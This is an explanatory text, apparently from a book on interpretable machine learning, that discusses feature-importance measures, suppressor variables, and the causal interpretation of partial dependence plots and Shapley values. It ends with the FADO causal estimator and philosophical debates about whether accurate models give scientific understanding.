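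For the first column, an analyst can train a model on one feature and compare it with a constant guess. For the second, she can retrain the full model without the feature, or shuffle the feature only among cases that are alike in the other features. *Relative feature importance* covers the cases in between. It shuffles a feature while preserving its relation to other features the analyst chooses, such as the biomarkers that are cheap to measure.

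Ordinary permutation importance doesn't reliably measure either column. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome is pure noise with a variance of 1 and the two features are exact copies of each other. The model f = x1 − x2 outputs 0 for every real case, which is the best possible prediction, and its squared error is 1. After x1 is shuffled, the copies no longer cancel out and the error rises to 3. The importance of x1 is therefore 2, although neither feature is associated with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero permutation importance does imply an association if the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome, but few analysts will be able to confirm that this condition holds.

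This can explain disagreements like the one over temperature in the bicycle rental data. Ewald and colleagues open with a similar case, in which permutation importance and leaving features out have four of their top six features in common but rank them differently.

### Confidence intervals for an importance

A feature's estimated importance may be nonzero by chance. If the claim is about one fitted model, the analyst can compare the model's losses with and without the feature on a single set of test cases. If the claim is about the learning algorithm or the data-generating process, she also has to retrain on different samples, because a different sample would have produced a different model.

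In practice she has only one data set and splits it repeatedly into training and test cases. The training sets overlap, so the results are not independent, and the usual standard error is too small. For J splits whose results have standard deviation s, the usual standard error is s × √(1/J). Nadeau and Bengio's correction replaces 1/J with 1/J plus the ratio of test cases to training cases. With 25 splits that each use 90% of the data for training, the standard error rises from 0.20s to 0.39s, so the confidence interval becomes almost twice as wide. Burk and colleagues report that Molnar and colleagues tested this correction for permutation importance and recommend it with 10 to 15 splits, while a later evaluation by another group recommends 25.

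Testing many features also raises the risk of false positives. If an analyst tests 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level, she should expect one of them to appear important. Burk and colleagues suggest strict corrections for multiple testing when the aim is to confirm a hypothesis. For exploration, they consider that limiting the expected share of false positives among the features that pass the test is often sufficient.

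None of this removes the bias that troubled Laura. Retraining the same algorithm shows how much its results vary, but not whether they vary around the truth. An interval for a learning algorithm is also an interval for the data-generating process only if the algorithm comes close to the optimal predictor.

### Models that predict equally well

Laura also found that different models with similar performance produced different curves. If several models predict equally well but rely on different features, we may learn little about the outcome by explaining any one of them.

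Suppose income and rent have a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome is their average plus noise with a variance of 1. Three lenders use different models. One predicts the outcome from income alone, one from rent alone, and one from the average of both.

| Model | Squared error | Permutation importance of income | Permutation importance of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.005 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Rent | 1.005 | 0 | 1.99 |
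| Average of both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two models have the same expected error, so comparing their accuracy can't show that one is better. The third model's expected error is only 0.005 lower. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0045, so the third model could easily have a higher test error than the others by chance. An analyst who trained only the first model would report that rent doesn't matter, while a colleague who trained only the second would report that only rent matters, and each would be right about their own model.

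Fisher and colleagues respond to this problem by studying a class of models instead of a single one. In the example, the importance of rent would range from 0 to about 2 across just these three models. The analyst can see from this range that her data don't determine how much a good model has to rely on rent.

Importance measures for the data-generating process avoid the ambiguity differently, because they refer to the optimal predictor rather than to any one good model. Leaving out either rent or income and refitting raises the smallest possible error from 1 to 1.005, but leaving out both raises it to almost 2. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that neither feature matters. When features overlap this much, it is better to measure their importance as a group as well as individually.

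Choosing an algorithm that always prefers one of the features doesn't solve the problem. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that a preference built into the training may select a model that the observations haven't identified. They discuss a harder version of the problem, in which the competing accounts differ about something nobody recorded. If health officials record a case of a disease for 5% of a population, 5% may have been infected and every case detected, or 10% may have been infected and half the cases detected. More records of the same kind would never distinguish between these possibilities. Finding more applicants whose income and rent differ would help with the first problem, but for the disease, officials need a different kind of evidence, such as tests on a random sample of people.

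### Suppressor variables

The models of income and rent were unreliable guides because there were several of them, but even a unique, perfect model can mislead someone looking for associations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so the same reading can be worrying in a young person and normal in an old one. A good model uses age to correct the reading. Age is a *suppressor variable*, a feature that has no association with the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

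We can write this with two independent normal variables, Z and D, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Z is the part of blood pressure related to the disease, and D is the part due to age. The features are measured blood pressure, X1 = Z + D, and age, X2 = D, in suitable units. The outcome is the severity of the disease, Y = Z. The model f = X1 − X2 predicts severity exactly. Severity is unrelated to age because Z and D are independent.

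A patient with X1 = 1 and X2 = 1 has above-average blood pressure, but her age accounts for all of the excess, so the prediction is 0. The marginal Shapley value of age is −1, because entering her age lowers the output by 1 compared with an average age. The conditional Shapley value is based on the expected output given what is known about her. That output is 0 if nothing is known, 0 if only age is known, 0.5 if only blood pressure is known (since on average half of any excess comes from Z), and 0 if both are known. Age therefore adds 0 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, so its conditional Shapley value is the average, −0.25.

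The other measures divide in a similar way:

| Measure | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value at (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Conditional Shapley value at (1, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| Slope of the partial dependence plot | 1 | −1 |
| Slope of the conditional partial dependence plot | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reduction in squared error, on its own | 0.5 | 0 |
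| Reduction in squared error, once the other is known | 1 | 0.5 |

A doctor who sees a value of −1 for age could easily conclude that older people have a milder form of the disease. Laura's kind of plot would have prevented this mistake. It averages over the blood pressures that actually occur at each age, so its curve for age is flat.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a closely related problem with two classes and correlated noise. LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and both kinds of Shapley value gave the suppressor nonzero importance. The nearest counterfactual changed the suppressor as well as the informative feature. Keeping only the highest-scoring features doesn't help, because the optimal model can give the suppressor more than twice the weight of the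 informative feature. The conditional partial dependence plot gave the suppressor zero importance, as did *Pattern*, a method for linear models that uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output.

In an earlier experiment, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested the methods on 100 generated data sets of 1,000 images with 8 × 8 pixels. The two classes differed in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, and the whole image contained further noise. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left.

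Wilming and colleagues counted a pixel as important only if it was associated with the class. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen important pixel above a randomly chosen unimportant one, so guessing would score 0.5. Even with a clear signal and almost perfect classification, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and Pattern scored close to 1. Permutation importance assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal.

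These experiments show that the problem is not limited to two-feature examples, but they are weaker evidence about which method is better. When a classifier is almost perfect, a pixel's covariance with the classifier's output is nearly the same as its covariance with the class, which is how the experiment defined importance. Pattern was therefore almost certain to do best. The permutation results may be a good description of the classifier, which needed the upper right corner to classify accurately.

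### Is a suppressor important?

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature is associated with the outcome on its own. They call this the *statistical association property* and argue that it is necessary for most uses of explanations, including scientific discovery and checking whether a model is sound. For example, a doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with a disease might reject a perfect model because it gives age high importance.

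The condition also matters for discrimination. In the blood pressure example, the output is exactly Z, so the predictions for old and young people have the same distribution. The model needs the age entry to keep the distributions the same. An auditor who took the Shapley value of −1 as evidence that older patients get lower predictions would be wrong, and deleting the age column would create the dependence on age that she was worried about.

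Defenders of the usual methods can reply that age *is* informative once blood pressure is known. Among patients with the same reading, younger ones have more severe disease, and knowing their age reduces the squared error from 0.5 to 0. Wilming and colleagues accept that a suppressor depends on the outcome given the other features, but they think such features can be of little practical interest and need a different interpretation.

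The second half of that answer is more convincing than the first. A doctor who must decide whether to record her patients' ages has good reason to be interested. The two coins are a harder case for Haufe and colleagues. Neither coin is associated with the outcome on its own, so under their condition a method would have to give zero to both, although together the coins determine the outcome. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention the hope that explanations could reveal diseases caused by complex interactions of several genes, and some of those genes might show no association individually. Wilming and colleagues concede that in nonlinear problems the information may lie entirely in how features combine.

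The association property is therefore a sensible requirement for identifying which features are associated with the outcome, but it is too strict as a general definition of importance. Reporting each feature's association with the outcome, both alone and given the other features, avoids much of the confusion. A feature whose association is 0 alone and 0.5 given the others could be a suppressor or part of an interaction, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a marker of the disease.

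Jill would need both figures before telling Jack that the algorithm had found a new marker. If patients with the disease have the same heart rates as everyone else, heart rate can't be a marker by itself, and the algorithm may only be using it to correct some other reading in the record.

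## When can an explanation be read as causal?

When Jill lowered the heart rate in Jack's record, the model no longer predicted the disease. This shows that the recorded heart rate affects the prediction, but not that a drug that slows Jack's heart would affect the disease. Both are causal claims, but a few queries to the model can establish what causes a prediction, whereas finding what causes an outcome requires knowledge about the world that a model and its training data usually don't contain.

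### Causes of the prediction

Some philosophers of machine learning argue that all model-agnostic explanations are causal explanations. They rely on an account by the philosopher James Woodward, on which a set of generalisations causally explains why Y has the value y if it meets three conditions:

1. The generalisations are at least approximately accurate, and so are the observations that X = x and Y = y.
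2. According to the generalisations, Y has the value y when an intervention sets X to x.
3. Some possible intervention would set X to another value x′, and the generalisations correctly describe the value that Y would then have.

Jill's finding meets all three if Y is the algorithm's output and X is the heart rate entry. The algorithm returns the diagnosis with the recorded heart rate but not with a lower one.

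Causal claims about the world are harder to establish, for three reasons. A regularity may not continue, an unmeasured confounder may be responsible for it, and nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. These problems don't arise for a static, deterministic model that is easy to query. An investigator chooses the inputs herself, so no confounder can influence them, and she can submit the same record with and without a change.

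But some explanations don't meet Woodward's conditions. In the lender example, the conditional Shapley value of rent was 0.4 even though changing the rent entry never alters the score, so the value doesn't identify a cause of the prediction. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) calls attributions such as LIME and SHAP "purely associational measures", suited to explaining a model's behaviour. This conflicts less with the philosophers' view than it seems to. LIME measures how changing an entry affects the output, which is causal, but the model it probes has learned only associations.

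Queries are also less conclusive when the explanation isn't about the model's own inputs. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that single pixels make poor explanations of an image classifier, and that the larger features people can interpret reintroduce confounding. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest patients and stamps its name on every X-ray, and a classifier responds only to the stamp. The classifier's predictions will vary with the fluid in patients' lungs, even though it ignores the lungs, because the hospital is a confounder of the fluid and the prediction.

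### Two worlds with the same data

For causes of the outcome, we can return to the lender whose score is the applicant's income, f = x1. Rent, x2, has a correlation of 0.8 with income, and both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We now add an outcome Y, the amount the applicant repays, which equals income plus noise in suitable units. As before, the correlation could have different causes, and we compare two of them:

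- In world A, rent affects income, through access to better-paid jobs. Income is 0.8 times the rent plus noise, and it affects repayment.
- In world B, income affects rent, through the choice of home. Rent is 0.8 times the income plus noise, and income also affects repayment.

If all the noise is normally distributed, income, rent and repayment have the same joint distribution in both worlds. The best predictor is f = x1 in both, because rent doesn't improve the prediction once the lender knows the income.

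Now a housing agency moves people to homes where the rent is one unit higher. In world A their incomes and repayments each rise by 0.8 on average, while in world B neither changes.

The partial dependence plot for rent is flat in both worlds because f ignores rent. That matches the effect of the move in B but not in A. The conditional plot, which Laura used for the Portuguese grades, has a slope of 0.8 in both worlds, so it matches the effect in A but not in B. Anything else the lender calculates from f and the data will be the same in both worlds, so it will be wrong about the move in at least one of them. More data of the same kind would not help. The lender needs to know how rents and incomes come about, or to see what happens when somebody moves.

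### When partial dependence is a causal effect

A partial dependence plot does show a causal effect under certain conditions. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that Friedman's formula for the plot is the same as one that Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effect of an intervention from observations. Let S be the feature of interest and C all the other features. Pearl's formula for the average outcome is

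E[Y | do(X_S = x)] = average over X_C of E[Y | X_S = x, X_C],

where the average uses the values of X_C in the whole population. If the model returns the expected outcome given all the features, the right-hand side is its partial dependence function. The left-hand side is the average outcome after an intervention. Pearl proved that the two sides are equal if C meets the *back-door criterion*:

1. C contains no effects of X_S, direct or indirect.
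2. C blocks every back-door path from X_S to Y. A path is a series of arrows in the causal diagram, regardless of their direction, and a back-door path is one with an arrow that points into X_S.

Back-door paths usually come from common causes, and including the common cause in C blocks the path. In the shared kitchen, the path from salt to the colander runs through the cook's plan. A model with both the plan and salt as features would return 1 for every pan of pasta and 0 for the rest. Forty of the 100 pans were for pasta, so its partial dependence would be 0.4 with or without salt, which matches what the visitor found by salting every pan. For the earlier model, whose only feature was salt, partial dependence rises from 0.07 without salt to 0.90 with it.

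In world B, income causes both rent and repayment and isn't an effect of rent, so the criterion is met for rent and the flat plot is correct. In world A, income is an effect of rent, which violates the first condition. The plot holds income fixed while varying rent, which removes the only way rent affects repayment. A new model trained on rent alone would have a plot with a slope of 0.8, which is correct in A and wrong in B. Whether to include income as a feature therefore depends on the causal diagram.

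The criterion also fails if the outcome affects the feature. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who estimates from students' grades how many hours they studied. Her model can be accurate, and the plot of predicted hours against grades will slope upward, but giving a student extra points won't change how long the student studied.

Zhao and Hastie apply the criterion to air pollution (the concentration of nitrogen oxides) in the Boston house price data. They assume that pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block all the back-door paths. In plots from three kinds of model, house prices hardly changed with pollution until it reached a high level, and then dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding, and they call their assumptions subjective judgements. The first assumption seems doubtful, since one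 of the other features is the share of poorer residents. If wealthier people move away from polluted areas, this share is partly an effect of pollution, as income was an effect of rent in world A.

Even with the right diagram, the model has to be accurate wherever the formula evaluates it, including on rare combinations of features. Hooker and Mentch's forests were unreliable on such combinations.

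### Asthma and pneumonia

In a well-known case from medicine, models learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives a different account from some retellings, in which researchers discovered this inside a neural network. It describes a mid-1990s project that compared several kinds of model for predicting whether a pneumonia patient would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, they had a 0.86 probability of ranking a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

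Another system in the project was less accurate but produced readable rules, and one of them linked asthma to a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

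For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 of these patients and kept another 4,352 for testing. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with lung disease or chest pain, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care.

Intensive care was an effect of the patients' asthma, not a common cause of asthma and survival, so it was not a confounder. In those hospitals, asthma may have lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying because it led to better care. The causal effect of asthma under the existing policy would then have been as misleading as the association, since the new system was going to change that policy. To decide who could safely stay at home, doctors needed to know P(death | asthma, do(outpatient)), the risk of death for someone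 with asthma if they did *not* admit her. The 46 features in the data did not include intensive care. Even if they had, there may have been too few asthma patients who went without it to estimate that risk.

A partial dependence plot of one of the networks would probably have shown the risk falling with asthma, which would have been faithful to the network and correct about the association. The researchers recognised the problem because they knew how hospitals treat asthma patients. Changing the weight from negative to positive also relied on this knowledge, since nothing in the data pointed to a positive weight. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting even their own readable model causally. Its curves would change if they added or removed correlated features, and they think its main benefit is raising questions for further investigation.

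### Shapley values with a causal diagram

If an analyst knows the causal diagram, she can use it in the explanation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change how the calculation fills in absent features. They define the value function as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

the average prediction after an intervention in the world sets the features in S to their values. The absent features then respond as the diagram implies. Marginal values are the special case in which no feature influences another.

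For the applicant one unit above average on both features, again only v({2}), the expected score when the rent alone is set, differs between the worlds. In world A, setting the rent to 1 raises the average income to 0.8, so v({2}) is 0.8 and the causal Shapley values are 0.6 for income and 0.4 for rent. In world B, setting the rent does not affect income, so v({2}) is 0 and the values are 1 and 0. Causal Shapley values therefore equal the conditional values in world A and the marginal values in world B.

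Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use the diagram to allow only feature orders in which causes come before their effects. Absent features follow their usual conditional distribution. In world A, rent must come before income, so rent gets the full 0.8 and income gets the remaining 0.2. Shapley flow, another method, assigns credit to the arrows of the diagram instead of the features.

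Causal and asymmetric values differ most clearly in a third world, C, where large cities raise both rents and incomes, but rents and incomes don't affect each other. The table shows the results for rent.

| Rent | A: rent raises income | B: income raises rent | C: cities raise both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on repayment of raising rent by one unit | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
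| Conditional Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Causal Shapley value | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

In world C neither feature causes the other, so the asymmetric calculation allows both orders and returns the conditional value. Heskes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to credit a feature in this case, because changing the rent would not affect the income.

Asymmetric Shapley values can also change when the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength. In the game that pays 1 if two fair coins land differently, each coin has a Shapley value of 0.25 when the payout is 1. If the analyst places the first coin before the second in the causal order, the first coin's asymmetric value drops to 0 and the second's rises to 0.5, even though the first coin has no influence on the second. Causal Shapley values don't change when such a link is added.

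The better way to divide credit may depend on what people want explained. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, season affects temperature, temperature affects bicycle rentals, and a model predicts rentals from temperature alone. The temperature is 13 °C on both an autumn day and a winter day. Suppose the average temperature is 10 °C over the year, 15 °C in autumn and 3 °C in winter, and each degree adds 100 rentals to the prediction. Both days' predictions are then 300 rentals above average.

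| | Marginal | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn day: season / temperature | 0 / +300 | +250 / +50 | +500 / −200 |
| Winter day: season / temperature | 0 / +300 | −350 / +650 | −700 / +1,000 |

Marginal Shapley values give the same explanation for two 13 °C days, although one is cool for autumn and the other is warm for winter. Asymmetric Shapley values credit the season with everything that follows from it, which Heskes and colleagues think resembles people's tendency to credit or blame the root cause in a chain of events. Causal Shapley values average the results of considering season before temperature and temperature before season.

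Causal Shapley values also separate direct from indirect effects. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when a feature takes its value and the distribution of the absent features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change in the prediction when that distribution shifts as a result. In world A, rent's 0.4 is entirely indirect and income's 0.6 is entirely direct. Michiels and colleagues split conditional values similarly, but their split relies on statistical dependence between features, so it can't distinguish worlds A, B and C.

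The name "causal Shapley values" can still mislead. These values divide credit, so even in world A the value for rent is half the effect of raising the rent. They also explain the prediction, not the outcome. In the teacher example, a student's grade would get all the credit for the predicted hours, because changing the grade changes the prediction even though it doesn't change the hours.

*Causal dependence plots* apply the same idea to curves. The method needs only query access to the predictor, but the analyst must supply a causal model of the features (*Causal Dependence Plots*, 2023). In one example, a model predicts graduates' starting salaries from their parents' income and their school's funding, and parental income affects the funding. One curve shows how the predicted salary changes if an intervention on parental income also changes the funding. Another keeps the funding at its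 recorded values and is identical to the partial dependence plot. For rent, the first kind of curve would have a slope of 0.8 in world A and be flat in worlds B and C.

### Which conditions guarantee an outcome?

Beckers uses a causal model for a different purpose, to find conditions that guarantee an outcome even when people act on the explanation. He describes a bank that grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times her savings exceeds 225,000. Her savings are an initial deposit plus 30% of her income. Customers with more than a million in savings also take out a safety deposit box.

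Everyone with a safety deposit box gets a loan, so a model trained on past applications might learn to approve anyone who has one. "Has a safety deposit box" would then be a perfect anchor, in Ribeiro and colleagues' sense, and also sufficient in the logical sense, because this model approves every record with a box. But renting a box doesn't get anyone a loan from the bank. To rule out such explanations, Beckers defines sufficiency in terms of interventions on the real system, and distinguishes three versions:

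- A condition is *weakly sufficient* if bringing it about guarantees the outcome, provided nobody intervenes on anything else.
- It is *directly sufficient* if bringing it about guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take.
- It is *strongly sufficient* along a set of variables if bringing it about guarantees the outcome as long as nobody interferes with the variables in that set, whatever happens to the rest.

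Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for a loan, since five times that amount already exceeds 225,000. An income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are only weakly sufficient. They lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, so the bank approves the loan. If the applicant hears only that her income and deposit are enough, she might spend 20,000 of her savings. The total then drops to 150,000, and the bank refuses. Her income and deposit are strongly sufficient along savings, so a complete explanation would also include the need to leave her savings untouched.

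These distinctions disappear if no feature affects another, and Beckers notes that many methods for generating advice assume this. His definitions assume that the analyst knows the causal model perfectly and that the model is deterministic, which he acknowledges is rarely realistic. They specify what a good explanation must guarantee, but they don't help the analyst discover the causal model.

### Learning causal effects from simulated worlds

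A recent method tries to estimate causal effects without a diagram. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, present a neural network that takes a table of recorded features and outcomes and estimates, for each feature,

τ = (E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)]) / σ,

where X is in standard deviations from its mean and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. So τ is the average change in the outcome when an intervention moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators (FADO) learns to estimate τ from simulations:

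1. A program draws a random causal model from eleven families, which include linear and nonlinear models, some with hidden confounders.
2. It generates a table of cases from this causal model, without any interventions.
3. It computes the true τ of every feature, which is possible because it knows the causal model.
4. The network estimates τ from the table alone, and training adjusts it to reduce the squared error.

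Training repeats this for 150,000 steps, with several simulated models at each step. The network can then handle a new table in a single pass. FADO analyzes the process that generated the table rather than explaining an already trained predictor. It is itself a black box with 14 million parameters.

Such a method is possible despite worlds A and B, which had identical data only because all the noise was normally distributed. Suppose instead that rents in world A were spread evenly over a range, and so was the noise in income. Incomes would then vary equally widely at every rent, but rents would vary less among people with very high or very low incomes than among people with average ones. In world B, with the same kind of noise, the reverse would hold. We can therefore infer the direction of the arrow from the data if the noise isn't normal, the relationship is linear, and there is no hidden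 confounder. Shimizu and colleagues published a method called LiNGAM that uses this fact in 2006.

### What FADO gets right and wrong

Flaxman's group first tested FADO on five simple causal structures, or *motifs*, with 50 random versions of each. For comparison, they trained an ensemble of decision trees and explained it with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. Arrows in the table point from causes to effects.

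| Motif | Feature | True τ | FADO | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause: X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Common cause: X ← Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Chain: X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| | M | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the outcome: Y → X | X | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Common effect: X → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

TreeSHAP gives an effect of the outcome as much credit as a direct cause, because both are equally useful for prediction. It gives almost none to the first feature in the chain, which is in the same position as rent in world A. FADO separates causes from non-causes in all five motifs, but its estimate for the direct cause is only half the true value. Flaxman and colleagues say FADO ranks features reliably but doesn't estimate effect sizes accurately.

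They then compared the estimates with the true effects in 500 random causal models of each kind, with five features each. The table gives the correlation between the two. In the last column, the estimate is each feature's plain correlation with the outcome.

| Kind of causal model | FADO | TreeSHAP | Plain correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-normal noise | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
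| Linear, hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

TreeSHAP is meant to explain predictions, not estimate effects, so its result is not a failure of the method. But the result shows the risk of using TreeSHAP to estimate effects, since simple correlations would have done better. FADO is less accurate when the noise is normal or a confounder is hidden, as theory predicts. LiNGAM did slightly better than FADO when its assumptions held, with a correlation of 1.00.

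Knowing the causal model also helps when there are hidden confounders. Do-Shapley computes Shapley values for the outcome itself under interventions. When Flaxman and colleagues gave it the true causal model in such cases, it reached 0.94, compared with 0.80 for FADO. Causal Shapley values, also given the true model, reached only 0.55, probably because they explain a prediction rather than the outcome.

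When the data fit several causal models, FADO's answer depends on how often each kind of model occurred in training. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the best possible network of this type returns the average effect over all the causal models that could have produced the table, weighted by their probability. They illustrate this with a single feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. If the feature causes the outcome, τ is 1.2, and if the outcome causes the feature, τ is 0. With normal noise and equal weights, the network should return 0.6, which is wrong in both cases. If the feature caused the outcome in nine out of ten such training models, the network should return 1.08 for the same table. These weights, known as the prior, are assumptions about the world, like a causal diagram, but they are harder for a user to see and dispute.

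Users can't reliably detect this problem from the reported uncertainty. Flaxman and colleagues computed 95% intervals by resampling the rows of the table. In linear models where the data don't determine the effects, these intervals contained the true effect of an actual cause only 25% of the time. Resampling measures how much the estimate varies between similar tables, but it doesn't account for the fact that every table from world A could equally have come from world B.

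The test models above came from the same families as the training models, so results on real data matter more. In 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. This was a relatively easy test, because randomisation removes confounding, so the association between treatment and outcome is the effect. FADO did worse on a laboratory device with adjustable lamps and several light sensors. It gave its highest estimate, 0.92, to a sensor that had no effect on the outcome, and only 0.66 to the blue lamp, whose measured effect was 1.70. Flaxman and colleagues write that TreeSHAP also ranked the irrelevant sensor highest, but in their results table that sensor comes third and the blue lamp comes first. However, FADO's estimates for the irrelevant sensors were among its most uncertain.

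Flaxman and colleagues also used data from a marketing experiment in which a retailer randomly chose which customers to e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. They added several misleading columns, including a "leak", which was a copy of the outcome with some noise. FADO had no information about which column recorded the e-mail. They had defined success as estimating the e-mail's effect correctly and the added columns' effects as about zero.

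| Column | True τ | FADO's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | 0.22 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.09 |
| Leak | 0 | 1.03 | 0.67 to 1.32 |

FADO gave effects close to zero to three columns of pure noise, but it failed on both columns in the table. TreeSHAP also ranked the leak first, and the e-mail third. Anyone who knew where the leak column came from should have found it easy to exclude, since changing a copy of the visit records can't make customers visit the website.

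## Does a faithful explanation of an accurate model explain the phenomenon?

Neither a more accurate model nor a more faithful explanation would have exposed the retailer's leaked column as a problem. The column was a copy of the outcome, so it was an excellent predictor, and an accurate model really does use it. Philosophers of science disagree about how far this generalises. They dispute whether scientists understand a disease when a network predicts it accurately and an explanation correctly describes what the network does.

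### Coins on a checkerboard

Much of the debate responds to Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She denies that a model's complexity is the main thing that keeps scientists from using it to understand a phenomenon, and she starts from a model simple enough to run by hand.

Thomas Schelling asked whether individual preferences alone could segregate neighbourhoods, without institutional racism. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, and left some squares empty to represent vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this continues until no coin meets that condition. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin in the minority stays where it is as long as at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

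The rule for moving coins explains how the simulation works. The simulation also provides a *how-possibly* explanation of segregation, which describes something that could cause it. A *how-actually* explanation would identify what did cause it in real cities, so Schelling needed evidence about how people choose their homes. About twenty years later, W. A. V. Clark tested the idea and found limited evidence that such preferences are one of the actual causes. If all segregation had resulted from institutional racism, the simulation would have worked the same way but explained nothing about real cities.

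Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Studying the program more closely doesn't reduce it. We learn the same things about cities from the simulation whether it runs on a computer or a Go board. Similarly, a climate modeller who needs factorials doesn't have to know which of several correct procedures computes them.

### Three networks

Sullivan then compares three deep neural networks that are about equally hard to understand. The first identifies melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they base biopsy decisions partly on that appearance. The patterns the network finds can therefore help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least for patients with white skin, whose photographs made up most of its training data.

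The second network, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of conditions, including schizophrenia, from medical records. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of the tests reveals little about who is ill. Sullivan infers that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The network can suggest correlations worth investigating, but it can't yet explain why anyone develops a disease.

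The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man with 91% accuracy, and a lesbian from a straight woman with 83%. Its developers, Wang and Kosinski, took this as support for the theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan considers the link uncertainty in this case vast.

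She argues that because the three networks are equally opaque, opacity can't be the reason we learn more from the first than from the third. The comparison does show that the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is the same in all three cases. To test whether opacity matters, we would have to compare a transparent model and an opaque one that are supported by equally good evidence.

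### Understanding the network as well

Räz (2024) notes in *ML interpretability* that he and Claus Beisbart have challenged Sullivan's view that scientists already understand networks well enough for this purpose. They object to the comparison with factorials. A climate modeller may not know how the program computes a factorial, but she knows what it should return for every number, whereas nobody knows a network's function in that way. Even black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels allow about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and researchers can't always anticipate how a slight change to one will affect the output.

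Researchers also don't fully understand why networks do well on new cases. In one experiment, networks that could learn to classify real images could also memorise the images after their labels were randomly shuffled. Good results on the training data therefore don't show that a network has found anything general. If scientists don't know which features a network relies on, they can't tell whether it succeeds because of something about the disease or because of a coincidence in the data. Link uncertainty thus depends partly on ignorance of the model. Räz makes the related point that we need some idea of how a model's predictions behave before we ask how they relate to the world.

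The pneumonia project supports this, since the researchers needed both readable rules and their knowledge of hospitals to recognise the problem with asthma.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Sullivan accepts that scientists need to know roughly what a network responds to. She thinks saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the output, can be enough. Räz and Beisbart doubt this, partly because each map covers only one image. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan also argues that scientists need more transparency when a wrong conclusion would do more harm.

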